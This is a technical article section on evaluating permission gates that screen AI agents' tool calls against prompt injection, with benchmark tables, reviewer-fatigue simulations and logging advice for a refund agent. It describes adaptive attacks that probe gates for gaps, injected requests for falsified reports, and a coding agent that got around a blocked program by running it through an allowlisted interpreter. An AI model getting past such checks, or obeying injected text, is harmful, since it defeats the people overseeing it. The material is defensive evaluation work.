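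A test with a real model should count both how often the model proposes the attacker's call and how often that call runs. Yu and colleagues did this for four banking tasks in which Progent had let attacks through, and found that their own gate had blocked 37 attempts to pay the attacker. A benchmark's attack success rate can also include goals that need no tool call. In Yu and colleagues' travel tests, 3.6 percent of attacks succeeded by the benchmark's count, but only 0.7 percent succeeded through a call that the gate had allowed.

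### Four gates and 33 attack variants

Aljumaily and colleagues compare gates of increasing strictness under the same conditions. Their test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read data, and the other seven can send email or web requests, write or delete files, run shell commands, and change configurations or industrial equipment settings.

The four gates form a ladder:

1. **Allowlist:** checks only the tool's name.
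2. **Naive argument checks:** also compare the values in the call, but make mistakes of the kind that let a disguised address or path through.
3. **Hardened argument checks:** correct most of those mistakes.
4. **Task-bound capabilities:** permit only what the current task requires, and stop confidential data from leaving.

The researchers collected 33 attack variants that do damage when nothing stops them, and counted how many each gate let through. They then simulated a fully compromised model, which tries every variant of every attack. Each kind of damage has a severity from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an ordinary email 5, running a shell command 8 and emailing confidential data 10. An action is severe if it scores at least 8.

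| Gate | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attack success | Severe actions | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Allowlist | 27 | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1 | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

The last three columns give results for whole episodes, in which the attacker succeeds if any one attempt works. The naive checks stop nine more variants than the allowlist, but they do no better against the compromised model because it keeps trying variants until one works.

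An easier test would have missed the difference between naive and hardened checks. Both gates let through 15 percent of attacks when the attacker made a single attempt and didn't vary the arguments. When the attacker adapted over as many as 25 attempts, 85 percent of attacks succeeded against the naive gate and 31 percent against the hardened one. A team that tests its gate with one fixed wording per attack could therefore choose the naive version without noticing that it is weaker.

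The 23 percent that remain with task-bound capabilities correspond to three of the 13 tasks. In these, the attacker misuses a call that the task permits, for instance by putting false statements into a report the agent is supposed to write, or a phishing link into an email it is supposed to send. Stricter argument checks can't prevent this. The damage is low on the study's scale, but the scale rates the tool and not the content, so a false safety report from a factory could be far worse than a rating of 3 suggests.

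The test also favours the strictest gate because the gate's permissions are the same as the checker's list of authorised actions, so their decisions can hardly differ. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the remaining types of attack more informative than the low rate. A real policy will have gaps, and when the researchers included each rule with a probability of only 80 percent, average harm with this gate rose from 0.69 to 1.62. At 60 percent, it rose to 3.21.

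### The same gates with real models

In a separate experiment, two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, worked on the same tasks behind the same gates. Each model ran 156 attacked episodes and 78 harmless ones per defence. The table shows how often each model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Gate | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: carried out | 7B: proposed | 7B: carried out |
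|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Allowlist | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The models attacked, so these runs do test the gates. But the attacks were static and nobody adapted them to the gate, which explains why naive and hardened checks look equally good here.

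All the attacks that got past the strictest gate, 2 for the smaller model and 12 for the larger, came from one task, in which the attacker uses hostile text to request a false report about a pressure reading. Each task had 12 attacked episodes, and the larger model falsified the report in all 12. Its 7.7 percent attack success rate is therefore an average of 100 percent in that task and 0 in the other twelve. The true rate could be higher, because the checker matched only the attacker's exact phrase and missed reworded versions of the same false claim.

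Task-bound capabilities helped the smaller model in the harmless episodes, a benefit that attack success doesn't measure. Without a gate, the model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40 percent of these episodes and completed half the tasks. With task-bound capabilities, it made none and completed 71 percent. The larger model completed 99 percent either way.

Two of the researchers also labelled 200 episodes by hand, and each agreed with the automatic count of proposed attacks in at least 96 percent of them. This supports the count, although labels from someone outside the team would have been stronger evidence.

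### Tired reviewers and repeated requests

The study's results on human approval come entirely from simulation. The simulated reviewer catches a harmful call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

Here L is the average number of approval requests per harmless task, used as a proxy for reviewer fatigue, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. If every harmless task produces one request, the reviewer catches 63 percent of harmful calls at first and about 30 percent after ten attempts.

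With a reviewer but no gate, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. Even when the researchers removed fatigue and the effect of repetition, it succeeded in 92.6 percent, because a reviewer who misses one request in ten will eventually miss one that matters. A cap on approval requests per episode, after which software refuses automatically, limits this:

| Requests per episode | Severe actions | Harmless tasks completed |
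|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

Review was more useful behind the strictest gate. Asking the reviewer only about severe calls changed nothing, because the gate had already blocked them all. But when the reviewer also saw less severe calls made after the agent had read untrusted data, attack success fell from 23.1 to 8.7 percent. This added 0.57 review requests per harmless task.

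The shop could reasonably cap approval requests at one per ticket, since few tickets need more than one refund. An attacker who sends many tickets gets a new request with each, so the shop also needs a daily cap.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches 90 percent may be generous. In the human-in-the-loop part of an experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3 percent) that went beyond the agent's task. At that rate, if each decision were independent, an attacker with three requests would have a 79 percent chance of getting at least one approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of lost or damaged files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't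 show what the command would do to the files.

The shop can test its approval screen by mixing harmful and legitimate requests, then counting how many harmful ones people approve and how many legitimate ones they reject. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes such a study, with 80 volunteers, 960 decisions and four screens. Two of the screens show the same facts in different layouts, which separates the effect of the layout from that of the information.

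### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the shop draws 300 hostile calls at random from a large collection and the gate stops them all. If the gate lets through a share p of the collection, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1 percent, that is about 4.9 percent, so a gate that bad would rarely produce a clean run. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p for which the probability is exactly 5 percent:

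p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99 percent

For other numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number gives a good approximation unless the number is small.

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 156 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The same calculation applies to harmless calls. ScopeGate refused none of the ten tested, but even if those ten were a random sample, the gate could still be refusing a quarter of the shop's legitimate calls.

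The bound covers only future calls drawn at random from the same collection, but an attacker chooses his calls. Suppose the gate has one gap, perhaps a single wrong policy in a large catalogue, that one random call in a thousand would reveal. A test with 300 random calls misses it 74 percent of the time. An attacker who finds it can use it in every ticket and succeed 100 percent of the time rather than 1 percent.

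Random trials are therefore a poor way to look for gaps. Testing every tool and every rule on both sides of its limit works better. The shop's refund rule has few enough conditions that a tester can violate each one separately and then in combination. To find attacks the tester hasn't thought of, the shop needs people or models that know the rules and try to get around them. No standard method for this exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum lists benchmarks and adversarial testing methods among the gaps in agent security, and Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy.

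### Evaluations by outsiders

Most results on gates come from the people who built them. The most extensive outside evaluation of gates in products is *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. Zhu and colleagues tested the built-in controls of six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot. They ran 2,500 trials on 23 tasks with one model, GLM-5.2, and switched each control on and off where the product allowed it. Attack success here means the share of checks for harmful effects that found one, and work completed means the share of checks on the user's task that passed.

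| Control | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Denylist of commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Permissions for tool servers | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |

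The results in the rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the controls. For example, the good result for denylists comes from two tasks, and Chen and Lin found that most real denylists have gaps an attacker could look for.

Command allowlists still let through half of the harmful effects. In one trial, Qwen Code's gate blocked an unauthorised program, so the agent ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the allowlist. Results for this control ranged from 18 percent in Qwen Code to 95 percent in gptme, so having an allowlist is weak evidence that a product is secure. Network isolation stopped nearly all harmful effects but also prevented about a quarter of the work, because some tasks had to download packages.

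Other outside tests are narrower. Yu and colleagues ran Progent, as did Narisetty and colleagues, but it is a research system and both groups develop their own defences. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses Claude Code's Auto Mode, which has a model screen the agent's actions, as a baseline for a competing approver. The paper uses gpt-5.6-luna as the screening model, so the results may differ from what Anthropic's customers get.

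Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the gate on a deployed support or refund agent. A shop that buys such a product should ask to run the scripted test itself. It should also check which controls are on. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the presence of 205 controls in 40 coding agents, and 109 of those were off until the user enabled them.

### What to log

An employee who investigates a call needs to know which inputs the gate had when it checked that call. Because the gate follows fixed rules, running it again on the logged inputs should give the same decision. If it doesn't, the log is missing something that affected the original decision.

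| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time, session, ticket and call number | Which events belong together |
| Agent, user and grant, with the grant's terms at that time | Who authorised the call |
| Tool, server address and hash of the definition | Whether the tool had changed |
| Arguments as the model wrote them and as the gate converted them | Whether the two differ in meaning |
| Source of each argument | Whether a value came from the ticket or from a record |
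| Records the gate consulted, with their values | Whether the order data was wrong or out of date |
| Version of the rules, result of each check, and decision | Which rule allowed or refused the call |
| Approver, contents of the approval screen, answer and time taken | What the employee knew |
| Idempotency key, payment reference and result | Whether money moved |
| Model version and the input it received | Which text led to the call |

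The log needs separate entries for the decision on a tool call and the result of the call. As *Agenra* points out, a permitted call can still fail, or its outcome may remain unknown. A log with only the decision could show a refund that the customer never received.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents may eventually have to produce auditable records of inputs, rationale and approvals. The rationale is the least reliable of these because the model writes it. The gate should store the log where the agent can't change it, and leave out passwords and keys. Since the entries contain customers' data, the shop also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

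Suppose a customer complains that the agent refused a proper refund of 90 dollars. The log shows that the gate read 60 dollars as already refunded, and the payment reference shows that this earlier refund had failed. The rule was right, but ordinary code had not cancelled the entry for the failed refund. If the log had not included the amount the gate read, the employee investigating the complaint might have loosened the rule instead.

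### Signs that a control is failing

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The payment company's statement has a refund that the gate never approved | A tool or a copied key bypasses the gate |
| Refusals stop completely | An update has disconnected the gate, or nobody is attacking |
| Refusals rise suddenly | An attack, a changed tool or a faulty new rule |
| One session sends many slightly different versions of a refused call | Somebody is looking for a gap |
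| An employee approves a long series of requests, each faster than the last | The employee has stopped reading them |
| Standing approvals and exceptions accumulate | The rules don't fit the work, and employees are getting around them |
| Refund totals stay just below the cap for days | An attacker knows the cap |
| Employees issue more refunds by hand | The gate refuses too much |

The first sign is the most serious, and a single case justifies stopping the agent. The others need interpretation. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agent-written code tend to approve more of it over time, with less scrutiny. Among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. The study recommends rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long series of approvals. Such a series also doesn't show that the requests were safe. *Let the Agent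 Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that software shouldn't treat them as a preference for future decisions.

To find out why refusals have stopped, the shop can have a script send one forbidden refund through the live route every day, using a test order that pays into the shop's own account. If the gate refuses the refund, it is still connected. If the money arrives, there is a fault, but the money stays with the shop. The shop should rerun the full set of scripted calls whenever somebody changes a tool, a rule or the way calls reach the gate.
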